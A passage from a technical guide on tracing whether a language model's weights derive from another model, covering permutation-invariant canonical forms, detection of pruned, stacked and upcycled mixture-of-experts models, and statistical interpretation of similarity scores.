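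A gated MLP needs a different rule for duplicates, because two neurons with the same row of G usually can't be merged into one. The product of their columns of D and rows of U can have rank 2, so their canonical form could use the singular value decomposition of that product instead.

Training is more likely to produce almost redundant neurons than exact duplicates. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) asks how few neurons a tanh network would need if each weight could change by up to a small tolerance. Deciding whether a given number of neurons is enough is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known.

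Farrugia-Roberts also gives a fast approximate method, which puts each neuron in the first group whose founding member is close enough. The groups can depend on the order in which it processes the neurons. Suppose three neurons have the same bias and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the tolerance is 0.1. Starting with 1.0 gives two groups, because 1.2 is too far from 1.0, but starting with 1.1 gives one group. A canonical form that used this method on neurons in their stored order could therefore give different results for a model and its reordered copy.

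### Why every rule has jumps

A better sorting rule can't remove these problems entirely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for permutations and rotations, every canonical form has some inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can cause a large change in the result.

Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and equal outgoing weights are enough to prove this for permutations. A canonical form has to list one of them first, say (1, 0). If both weight vectors turn gradually together around the origin, they stay a distance of 2 apart, so a rule without jumps has to keep listing the same neuron first.

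After half a turn, the neuron listed first has weights (−1, 0) and the other has (1, 0). The layer contains the same two neurons as at the start, so a canonical form should again list (1, 0) first, but it lists (−1, 0) first, a contradiction. The two neurons were never identical, so excluding duplicates does not help.

Sign rules are discontinuous for the same reason. Rotating a row of U and the matching column of D by 180 degrees negates both, which gives an equivalent neuron.

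Dym and colleagues use homology, which describes the holes in a space, to show that rotations in two or more dimensions have no continuous canonical form when there are at least as many vectors as dimensions. If reflections are also allowed, the result requires more vectors than dimensions. Llama 2 7B meets both conditions, with 32,000 embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. The two-dimensional case applies to the angle of a rotary pair, where changing the chosen entry from 0.001 to −0.001 makes the rule turn the whole pair by 180 degrees.

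A jump does no harm if the model's weights are far from it. Sorting, for example, works well when all the keys are far apart, but a layer with thousands of neurons will almost always have some near ties.

### Ways to handle the jumps

Dym and colleagues propose weighted frames, which keep several candidate forms instead of one. Each candidate sorts the neurons along a different direction in weight space and counts for less in the average as two neurons approach a tie along that direction. Averaging a continuous function over the candidates in this way keeps it continuous.

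They tested the idea by turning images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order and training a network to recognize the digits. Sorting the points gave an accuracy of 85.6%. A weighted frame reached 88.7% with 25 random candidates per image, but only 74.2% with one.

The method does not scale easily to language models. For the gate weights of a single MLP layer in Llama 2 7B, an examiner would need about 45 million directions to guarantee that at least one has no ties. The examiner could sample a few directions instead, but would lose the guarantee.

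A simpler approach is to tolerate small disagreements when comparing two canonical forms. The examiner can compare each neuron in one form with those in the other that have similar sort keys, and choose the best match. When two singular values are nearly equal, the examiner can compare the planes that their directions span instead of the individual directions. The plane is stable as long as the other singular values are well separated from these two.

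The examiner can also use symmetric functions, such as sorting the keys, which give the same result for any order of the neurons. If the keys 1.000 and 1.001 become 1.002 and 1.001, the sorted list changes from (1.000, 1.001) to (1.001, 1.002), so each entry changes by only 0.001. François and Ravera similarly propose describing transformers by invariant products and inner products instead of choosing a standard basis.

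### Hashes and pairwise alignment

A registry could save space by storing only a cryptographic hash of each canonical form. The hash can identify a copied model if only its MLP neurons were reordered. The registry can sort the neurons by their first stored weight in G, using the next weight to break ties. Sorting moves the numbers without changing them, so the original and the copy end up with the same hash.

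A rotated copy is harder to identify because its weights have been rounded, so rotating them back does not restore the original bits. Even reordering the stream's channels alone can change the hash, because the computer may then add numbers in a different order when it finds the principal axes, which can change the last digit of the result.

Rounding the weights before hashing doesn't solve the problem. If we round to two decimal places, 0.1249 becomes 0.12 and 0.1251 becomes 0.13. If light fine-tuning moves even one weight in a million across a rounding boundary, about 6,700 rounded weights in Llama 2 7B change, and the hash changes too, just as a hash of the original file would. A mismatch is therefore no evidence against a shared origin, although a match is very strong evidence of an exact copy.

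Pairwise alignment copes much better with such changes because it compares all of a neuron's weights, and two neurons with nearly equal sort keys, such as 1.000 and 1.001, may have completely different weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues shuffled one layer in each of nine image and video models and matched the neurons to the originals by cosine similarity. Even after up to 10% more training, the matching returned every neuron to its original position. In the image classifier ResNet50, it was still perfect with 4-bit weights, although the model's error rate had risen to 99.9%.

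A compromise is to align every model to a common reference, as in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) does the same to prepare networks as training data for a model that generates weights. But if a model is unrelated to the reference, one of its neurons may match several reference neurons about equally well, and a little fine-tuning can change the pairing.

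For a large library of models, it makes sense to use canonical forms or invariants to find a few likely relatives, then align each directly with the model in question.

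## Recognize copied layers in resized models

Developers often resize a trained model because reusing its weights costs less than training a new one from scratch. They may add layers to a small model or delete some from a large one, then train the result further. The new model can contain most of the old one's weights, but the two have different numbers of layers, neurons or channels, so an examiner can't pair all their parts one to one.

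### Splitting a neuron

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to turn a trained network into a larger one that computes the same function. The goal was to speed up experiments by starting each new network from the best previous one.

To widen a layer, they copy a neuron with its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights among the copies. The table shows this for neuron A, which had an outgoing weight of 3 in the two-neuron network from the first section.

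| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight, equal split | Outgoing weight, unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first copy | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A, second copy | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | −1, 2 | −1 | −1 |

For the input (1, 2), both copies of A compute 4 and B computes 3. The equal split gives 1.5·4 + 1.5·4 − 3 = 9 and the unequal split gives 1·4 + 2·4 − 3 = 9, the same as the original network's output. Any two outgoing weights for the copies of A that add up to 3 preserve the output for every input.

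If the outgoing weights are split equally, both copies receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay identical and the extra neuron is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, which slightly changes the output. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the outgoing weights unequally, which preserves the output exactly and still lets the copies develop differently. It widens attention by copying whole heads and splitting their output weights in the same way. In a gated MLP, one would copy a neuron's rows of G and U and split its column of D.

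### Widening the residual stream

Adding channels to the residual stream is harder, because each normalized value depends on all the channels. Suppose the stream contains (4, 2, 0). LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, and divides by the root mean square of the result, which gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). If we copy the first channel, the stream becomes (4, 2, 0, 4) and its mean rises to 2.5. The second channel's normalized value then changes from 0 to a negative number, and no fixed gain can correct this for every input.

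Copying every channel once avoids the problem, since the mean and the root mean square stay the same. But developers often want other sizes, such as 768 channels instead of 512. LEMON handles these by filling each new channel with the average of the existing ones. In the example, the stream becomes (4, 2, 0, 2), and LayerNorm gives (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). Multiplying the gains by √(3/4) restores the original values, and the new channel stays at zero. Wang and colleagues produce the averages by adding a row to each matrix that writes to the stream. The new row is the average of the matrix's other rows. They treat the embeddings in the same way.

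RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so in a Llama-style model the new channels can contain zeros. Adding zeros lowers the root mean square, so the gains need the same correction.

### Adding layers

A new block leaves the model's output unchanged if it adds zero to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues set the block's last matrix (W_O or D) to zero and can then copy its other weights from a neighboring layer or draw them at random. Alternatively, they give two copies of a neuron outgoing weights that cancel, such as 2 and −2.

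*Net2Net* has no residual stream, so it inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works with ReLU because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that sigmoid and tanh lack this property.

LLaMA PRO, one of the methods compared in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025), inserts copied layers whose output is initially zero, then trains only the copies. The original layers keep their exact weights, so they are easy to recognize.

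Other developers accept a temporary loss of quality. In *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues took two copies of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, removed the last 8 from one and the first 8 from the other, and stacked the rest. In the resulting 48-layer model, a copy of the source's layer 24 feeds into a copy of its layer 9. Performance dropped at first but recovered quickly with further pretraining. They avoided stacking two complete copies because layer 32 would then feed into layer 1, a bigger jump that they expected to take longer to repair. *XMainframe* (2024) used the same method to grow DeepSeek-Coder 7B from 30 layers to 48.

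### Traces of growth

These methods leave patterns inside the enlarged model, which an examiner can look for before having any idea of its source.

| Trace | Cause | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rows of G and U, with proportional columns of D | Split neurons | Rows drift apart, columns lose their proportion |
| Two heads with the same query-key product and proportional value-output products | Copied heads | The products become merely similar |
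| Rank lower than the matrix's size | Widened residual stream | Zero singular values become small ones |
| W_O or D equal to zero | Added layers | The matrix fills in, but may stay unusually small |
| The same layer at two positions | Stacked layers | Both copies drift away from the source |

The columns of D quickly stop being proportional. Two copies of a neuron have the same activation at first, so their outgoing weights receive the same gradient. Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 might become 1.1 and 2.1, which changes their ratio from 2 to about 1.9. The incoming weights start with gradients proportional to the outgoing weights, but Adam largely evens out these size differences, so the rows of G and U may stay alike for longer. An examiner should start with those rows and look for pairs whose cosine similarity is far above that of other pairs in the layer.

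Splitting MLP neurons does not usually lower a matrix's rank. In Llama 2 7B, G has 11,008 rows but only 4,096 columns, so its rank can't exceed 4,096 even before splitting. Widening the residual stream does leave a trace. If the width grows from 4,096 to 6,144, the embedding matrix still has rank at most 4,096, so at least 2,048 of its singular values are zero. Further training makes these values positive, but by Weyl's inequality none can exceed the largest singular value of training's change to the matrix. After light training, the singular values should therefore still drop sharply after the 4,096th, which also shows the source model's width. A gradual decline is much weaker evidence, because ordinary trained matrices have small singular values too.

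In an added layer, a zero matrix starts to change at the first training step. The matrices before it receive no gradient in that step, because the zeros block their effect on the output. A copied layer's G and U can therefore still resemble a neighbor's when D no longer looks unusual.

An examiner can easily find repeated layers by comparing a model's layers with each other. In SOLAR 10.7B, layers 9 to 24 and layers 25 to 40 started as the same 16 layers. If both copies of a layer move the same distance from the source in unrelated directions, they end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the source. If the examiner has the source, comparing each copy with it is therefore more sensitive.

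None of these traces identifies the source. Many developers enlarge their own models, so the examiner still has to compare the layers with those of a candidate parent.

### Finding where each layer came from

The examiner scores every layer of one model against every layer of the other, which gives 48 × 32 = 1,536 scores for SOLAR 10.7B and Mistral 7B. In MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein use the value matrices for this step, after undoing any rotation they found in the embeddings. If the streams have different widths, the cross-product of the embeddings is rectangular, but dropping its stretch factors still gives a map from one stream to the other.

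Deleting layers doesn't change the order of those that remain, so Zhang and Goldstein look for the best ordered matching, in which the pairs can't cross. Suppose a model with three layers is the possible source of a model with two:

| Source layer | Layer 1 of the smaller model | Layer 2 of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Ignoring order, the highest total is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, but this pairs source layer 1 with layer 2 and source layer 2 with layer 1. The best ordered matching pairs source layers 2 and 3 with layers 1 and 2, for a total of 1.1. A short calculation finds it for models of any depth. Let T(i, j) be the best total for the first i layers of one model and the first j of the other, and s(i, j) the score of layers i and j. Then

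T(i, j) = max(T(i−1, j), T(i, j−1), T(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j)).

The first two options leave a layer unmatched, and the third pairs layers i and j. The examiner should first set scores typical of unrelated layers to zero, or the procedure will pair unrelated layers.

An ordered matching uses each source layer only once, so it would leave at least 16 of SOLAR's 48 layers unmatched. If a model may contain repeated layers, it is better to look at the whole table of scores. Zhang and Goldstein did this for SOLAR and found two clear lines in the table. SOLAR's first 24 layers match layers 1 to 24 of Mistral 7B, and its last 24 match layers 9 to 32, as Kim and colleagues describe.

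### Layers that survived pruning

Meta says it made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Goldstein traced all 16 layers of the 1B model to particular layers of the 8B model. Zhu and colleagues studied both models and several others with their activation test, which checks whether G and U give the same pairing of neurons. They applied it to every pair of layers. The test can compare models of different widths because every neuron produces one number per token.

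| Pruned model | Source | Source layers found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 6, every third layer from 9 to 30, then 31 and 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B (depth-pruned) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 15, and 32 |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | All 32 |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 layers, for 23 of the model's 24 |

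The first row comes from Zhang and Goldstein. Zhu and colleagues found 13 of the same 16 layers and missed those from positions 24, 27 and 30. One method uses weights and the other uses activations, yet they agree on every layer that both identified. The regular spacing also makes a chance result implausible.

Layer order can help narrow down the source of a layer that has no match of its own. In Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, layer 10 matches source layer 12 and layer 12 matches source layer 16, so layer 11 probably came from source layer 13, 14 or 15.

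The 3B model also has fewer neurons per MLP than its source, 8,192 instead of 14,336. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons retained in the first layer came from all over the original layer, not just its first 8,192 positions. An examiner who compared only the first 8,192 rows would miss roughly 40% of the matches.

### Why activations give a blurred map

Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with REEF, an earlier method that scores layers by the centered kernel alignment of their activations. REEF's map of layer similarity was blurred for SOLAR and Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.2 1B and its source, REEF gave high scores to so many pairs of layers that the true correspondence was not visible. It also scored some pairs above 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two unrelated models for which MDIR showed only noise.

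The residual stream probably explains much of why REEF gives neighboring layers similar scores. Each layer adds one update to everything earlier layers wrote to the stream, so neighboring layers have similar activations. Their value matrices don't overlap in this way. REEF may still detect that two models are related, but its scores are poor evidence of which original layer each copied layer came from.

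### Models that reuse only some parts

StripedHyena-Nous 7B combines attention with another kind of layer, and some of its layers come from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues compared individual matrices in the first block of each model. For each pair of matrices, they matched the rows and tested whether matched rows were at similar positions. A smaller p-value means the result is harder to explain by chance.

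| Matrix | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Key | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Value | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| MLP gate (G) | 0.517 |
| MLP up (U) | 0.716 |
| MLP down (D) | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models probably share their embeddings and some attention matrices. The value matrix is the strongest evidence. The test assumes that rows have no natural order, but tokens have a fixed order in the vocabulary and rotary pairs have fixed speeds, so the p-values for the embeddings, queries and keys may overstate the evidence. The MLP result is puzzling, because a copied MLP should match in G and U as well as in D.

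Upstage, the company behind SOLAR 10.7B, reported much less reuse in *Solar Open 2*, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters. According to the model card, the developers carried over only 2.3% of the weights from its 102-billion-parameter predecessor, Solar Open 1. These were the weights that still fitted after the architecture changed, and the rest started from random values. Upstage then trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens.

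By the definition used here, the two Solar models share an origin, but only in those weights. A score for the whole model could easily miss this. If 2.3% of a model's weights were exact copies and the rest were unrelated and similar in magnitude, the overall cosine similarity would be about 0.02. To find reuse on this scale, an examiner has to test matrices separately and then correct for the number of tests.

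### A layer retrained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether replacing a layer's weights would hide its source. In Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, they replaced one MLP at a time with a randomly initialized one that had twice as many neurons. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the matching layer of Llama 2 7B.

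The test detected all 32 replacements, 31 of them with p-values of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or less. The weakest result, a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, came from layer 31, where the training had gone badly. That layer's final error was 2.3, compared with at most 0.012 for the others.

The new neurons matched the old ones even though they started from random weights. This suggests that a gated MLP's function largely determines its neurons, as the identifiability theorems would suggest, although they don't cover this design. A match in a single MLP therefore doesn't prove that anyone copied its weights, because someone may have trained it to imitate the original. Ordinary distillation is different, because the student learns only from the teacher's final outputs and has its own residual stream. Here the new MLP had to work in the old model's residual stream, and the other layers were still direct descendants of Llama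 2.

Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of imitation to test models without gated MLPs. For each model in a pair, they train a gated MLP to reproduce the model's first MLP, then compare the two replacements. GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while three unrelated pairs gave values between 0.36 and 0.77.

### Comparing activity over time

Cosine similarity needs two lists of equal length, and Zhu and colleagues' exact tests need two models with the same architecture. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, avoid these limits with a method called Functional Network Fingerprint, which they adapted from brain imaging:

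1. Run both models on the same ten passages of text and record the output of a transformer block at every token.
2. In each model, use independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of channels that tend to be active together.
3. Average the activity of each group's main channels at every token. Each group then has one number per token, regardless of the model's width.
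4. Compute the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, and average it over the passages. The highest of these 4,096 averages is the score.

Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong. The table compares their scores with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure REEF uses. Mistral 11B is a community model made from Mistral 7B by the same stacking method as SOLAR.

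| Models | Functional Network Fingerprint | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral 11B | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and GLM4 9B | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The fingerprint separates the two stacked models from the unrelated families in the last two rows, while CKA does not. But it scores Qwen2.5 7B and 3B almost as high as Mistral and SOLAR. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because they consider models of different sizes in the same family to have a common origin. An examiner looking for a shared origin would usually have to call it a false positive. Step 4 also assumes that both models split the text into the same number of tokens, which models from different families often don't.

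A high score is therefore a reason to examine two models more closely. Comparing their weights layer by layer can then distinguish a resized copy from a sibling that its developer trained separately.

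## Recognize dense models turned into mixtures of experts, and reordered experts

Another way to enlarge a model is to give each layer several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. In this design, called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the experts, so the model can hold many more weights than a dense model (one with a single MLP per layer) without needing much more computation per token.

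A matrix R, the router, chooses the experts. It has one row per expert, and the dot product of row i with the normalized stream vector x is expert i's score. In a common version, the layer keeps the k highest scores, uses softmax to turn them into weights g that sum to one, and outputs

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and unselected experts have weight zero. Suppose experts A, B and C score 2, 0 and 1, and k is 2. The layer selects A and C with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Other models apply softmax to all the scores before selecting the highest, and many have shared experts that process every token.

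### Which experts can change places

Listing the experts as C, A, B and reordering the router's rows in the same way gives the scores 1, 2 and 0. The layer still selects A and C with the same weights, and the sum doesn't depend on their order. In general, replacing R with PR, for any permutation matrix P, leaves the output unchanged if the experts are reordered in the same way. Moving an expert without its router row would send it the wrong tokens. If the model stores a bias for each expert, the bias has to move too.

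Each expert is an MLP, so one can also reorder its neurons independently of those in other experts. When the model simply adds the outputs of its shared experts, one can move neurons between those experts too.

Softmax routers have one more symmetry. Adding the same vector v to every row of R adds v·x to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. An examiner should therefore subtract each router's average row from all of its rows before comparing two routers. The router also takes its input from the residual stream, so gain folding and rotations change it in the same way as G and U.

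Some designs allow fewer reorderings. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model that later drew a public accusation of copying. The model divides its 64 routed experts into eight groups of eight. The router applies softmax to all 64 scores and then selects the highest-scoring expert in each group. Placing each group on its own processor gives every processor the same amount of work.

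Suppose there are only two groups, with scores 4 and 3 in the first and 2 and 1 in the second. The router selects the highest-scoring expert in each group, so it selects those with scores 4 and 2. If the experts with scores 3 and 2 trade places, the router selects those with scores 4 and 3 instead, and the output changes. Experts can therefore be reordered within their group, and whole groups can be reordered, but moving a single expert to another group can change the output. The number of possible orderings per layer is the same as for the query heads of Llama 2 70B, which also form eight groups of eight.

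### How developers upcycle a dense model

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced a cheap way to make a mixture of experts from a trained dense model:

1. Copy the embeddings, attention layers, normalization layers and output matrix.
2. Replace some of the MLPs, usually half in their experiments, with sets of experts. Each expert starts as an exact copy of the MLP it replaces.
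3. Add routers with random weights.
4. Continue training. The experts drift apart because they receive different tokens.

If the router's weights sum to one, the new layer at first gives the same output as the old MLP, since 0.73E(x) + 0.27E(x) = E(x). In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' language experiments, a mixture trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original compute to catch up with an upcycled mixture. *OLMoE* (2024) found in a later test that 25% was enough.

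Exact copies can be slow to specialize, so developers often alter them first. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) randomly choose half of each expert's neurons and draw new weights for them with the same mean and spread as the old ones. They replace a neuron's rows of G and U and its column of D together, and leave the other neurons unchanged. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) instead replaces weights individually, each with probability 0.55, and keeps a shared expert as an unchanged copy of the parent's MLP.

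Other methods divide the MLP into smaller experts. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, cut each MLP into eight parts and copy each part eight times. To reproduce the original MLP, the router must select one copy of every part, so the router's 64 rows start as eight different rows, each repeated eight times. Traces of this repetition may remain in a lightly trained model.

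The routing weights also shrink the output by a factor of about 64. He et al. compensate by multiplying the MLP matrices by 4. The nonlinearity in their 15-billion-parameter model squares its input, so this scaling multiplies the output by 4³ = 64. The factor of 4 changes the direct distance between the expert and the parent, but not their cosine similarity.

*Mamoda2.5* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and video, gives each expert a different random selection of 1,024 of the parent's 14,336 neurons. *Marco-MoE* (2026) combines slicing, rescaling and partial reinitialization.

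These methods usually leave the embeddings and attention intact. Branch-Train-MiX is an exception. It first trains copies of the dense model on different data, then uses their MLPs as the experts and averages their other weights.

Experts that don't match the parent don't rule out upcycling, because some upcycled models inherit nothing in their experts. Nakamura and colleagues also tried replacing every MLP weight and keeping only the other parts of the parent. A model made this way from a 1.5-billion-parameter parent, with eight experts per layer, averaged 38.9 on benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for training from scratch, 37.4 for exact copying and 40.3 for replacing half of the neurons.

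### Start with the embeddings and attention

It is best to start with the parts that upcycling usually preserves. Zhang and Goldstein used their MDIR method to compare Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with Qwen1.5-1.8B, the dense model it came from, and got a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. By the method's formula, this corresponds to a trace of about 1,300 out of a possible 2,048.

The embedding and attention comparisons both showed clear diagonals, so the channels were still in their original order. Yoon and colleagues also found that the standard deviations of the attention matrices follow similar curves across the layers of these two models.

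Qwen2-57B-A14B is harder to trace from its experts alone. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they made it from Qwen2-7B by copying the MLPs, shuffling the neurons, extracting small experts and reinitializing half of each expert's parameters. They then trained it on another 4.5 trillion tokens. Both models have 28 layers, a width of 3,584, and the same numbers of query and key-value heads. Zhang and Goldstein's method identified the two models as related from their embeddings, without matching any experts.

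As a negative control, Zhang and Goldstein compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with Kimi-K2-Instruct. Both are very large mixtures of experts with similar designs, but different companies developed them independently. MDIR found no clear pattern and no significant p-value, so the similar design alone did not produce a match.

### Compare the experts with each other

The next step is to compare the experts within each layer. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for three models. In Mixtral 8x7B, most pairs of experts had a cosine similarity between 0.2 and 0.4. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which were trained from scratch, it was close to zero.

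Differences in neuron order could have hidden a match, so Lo and colleagues also looked for the best pairing of neurons between experts. The similarities in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 were still only around 0.01. Mixtral's best pairing stayed close to the stored order, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with about zero for the other two. Mixtral's experts therefore have similar neurons in largely the same positions, as they would if they had been copied from a single MLP.

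Mistral has not disclosed how it trained Mixtral. Lo and colleagues found that its experts had a similarity of about 0.6 to the MLPs of the dense Mistral 7B, higher than their similarity to one another. If the experts drifted from a shared parent in unrelated directions and each has similarity c to that parent, two experts have similarity c² to each other, which is lower than c. For c = 0.6 this gives 0.36, within the range that Lo and colleagues measured.

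Averaging the experts can make the parent easier to recognize, because unrelated drifts partly cancel. With n experts of equal size, the average has similarity

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

to the parent. For eight experts with c = 0.6, this is about 0.90. The neurons must be in the same order in every expert before averaging, and the gain is smaller if the experts drifted in similar directions.

Weights are a better guide than outputs here. Lo and colleagues found that Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs for every token in a short test, even though their weights were almost unrelated.

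### Match each expert to the parent's MLP

To find copied neurons, the examiner uses linear assignment to pair each expert's neurons with those of the suspected parent. The two sets can differ in size. In Qwen2-57B-A14B, an expert has 2,560 neurons and the parent's MLP has 18,944, so pairing any one expert leaves most of the parent's neurons unmatched.

The table shows what different starting points would give before any further training, assuming that weights average about zero and that new random weights have the same spread as the old ones.

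| How each expert starts | Similarity to parent | Similarity between experts | Neurons that match the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | All, at 1 |
| Noise as large as the weights, added to half of them | 0.82 | 0.67 | All, at about 0.82 |
| Half of the neurons replaced | 0.50 | 0.25 | Half, at 1 |
| 55% of individual weights replaced | 0.45 | 0.20 | All, at about 0.45 |
| Random 1,024 of 14,336 neurons | Sizes differ | About 0.07 after matching | All, at 1 |

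Replacing half of the neurons and replacing 55% of the individual weights give similar overall scores, but matching the neurons distinguishes the two. Replacing neurons leaves some that match exactly and others that are unrelated, while replacing individual weights weakens every match. *Qwen2 Technical Report* does not specify which kind of replacement the model's developers used, so an examiner should look for both patterns.

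Comparing experts only with each other can miss upcycling, as the last row shows. Two random selections of 1,024 neurons share only about 73, although every neuron in both came from the parent.

### How further training changes the similarity

How much training lowers these scores depends on the learning rate as well as the number of training tokens. He et al. upcycled a 2-billion-parameter model and trained it on 0.1 trillion tokens. When they kept the learning rate at its low final value from pretraining, the experts' average similarity to the parent's MLPs stayed close to 1. When they raised the rate at the start and then lowered it gradually, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

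*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that upcycling improves a model more slowly when its dense parent has trained for longer. The paper attributes this to the copied weights already being close to a good solution, which makes it harder for the experts to diversify.

Experts can also drift in similar directions. In October 2026, *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* compared the weight changes in a biomedical expert and a legal expert that had started as identical copies. With ordinary training, the changes had a high cosine similarity. They were much less similar when each expert learned only from its own subject.

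When two experts change in similar ways, they stay more similar to each other than c² predicts. An examiner therefore can't tell how far they have moved from their parent by comparing them only with each other.

### Match experts between two mixture models

If both models are mixtures of experts, the examiner has to match the experts before matching their neurons. For two models with 64 experts each, trying every pair would mean solving 64 × 64 = 4,096 large neuron assignments per layer. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) avoids this by first comparing experts through Gram matrices, which don't depend on neuron order.

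For the gate weights G, one such matrix is GᵀG. Reordering the neurons changes G to PG but leaves GᵀG the same, because (PG)ᵀPG = GᵀPᵀPG = GᵀG. For example, if G has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), GᵀG has rows (10, 2) and (2, 4), and swapping the two neurons gives the same result.

The examiner computes the distance between these matrices for every pair of experts, then solves one linear assignment problem to pair the experts. A second assignment within each pair matches the neurons, so 64 experts need only 64 neuron assignments. A rotation Q of the residual stream would change GᵀG to QGᵀGQᵀ, so the examiner has to undo it first. For U and D, the product DU is a better choice than separate Gram matrices, because it also stays the same when one is scaled up and the other is scaled down to compensate.

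The routers provide a further check, because matched experts should have similar router rows after each router's average row is subtracted. In a model with grouped routing, experts from one group should also match experts from a single group in the other model.

### Similar experts without a known parent

Similar experts within a layer suggest a common starting point, but they don't identify it. The developer may have upcycled its own unreleased dense model, or started every expert from the same random weights. In either case, the experts can resemble each other without resembling another company's model.

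A match with a particular dense model is much stronger evidence, especially if the embeddings, attention and experts all match that model. Even then, both models could descend from an earlier, unreleased checkpoint. If no candidate matches, the examiner can keep the average of each layer's experts as an estimate of the missing parent and compare it with dense models released later.

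## Turn a similarity score into evidence

A similarity score of 0.75 can be strong evidence of a shared origin or no evidence at all, depending on how unrelated models score with the same method. Tang and colleagues measured this baseline for several fingerprints, including three that compare activations instead of weights. REEF uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). AttnDiff compares how two models' attention patterns differ between conflicting prompts. TrFP, their own method, measures how far each layer moves the residual stream.

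| Method | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 100% |
| HuRef's invariants | 0.933 | 0.003 | 100% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |

With a cutoff of 0.5, REEF would classify every unrelated pair as related, partly because CKA is statistically biased. Tang and colleagues generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 entries, and CKA gave them a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated language models averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 when the researchers replaced all their weights with random numbers, so training had made the models more alike.

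Raw distances between weights can mislead too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some related models were further apart than some unrelated ones. Two models with small weights are close together whatever their origin.

One remedy is to score many unrelated pairs with the same method. If a suspicious pair scores higher than all 99 comparable unrelated pairs, the chance that another unrelated pair would do so is 1 in 100. Establishing a chance of one in a million this way would take 999,999 unrelated pairs, far more than can be formed from independently trained language models.

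### The null hypothesis

The examiner tries to reject the null hypothesis, which here is that the two models started from independent random weights. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If a test is valid, at most 1% of unrelated pairs get a p-value of 0.01 or less.

Under this null hypothesis, the two models may have the same design and training data. The examiner needs to know what scores such models would get if their initial weights were independent. Retraining one of them from thousands of new random starts would show this, but it would take an enormous amount of computation.

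### Use reordered copies as comparisons

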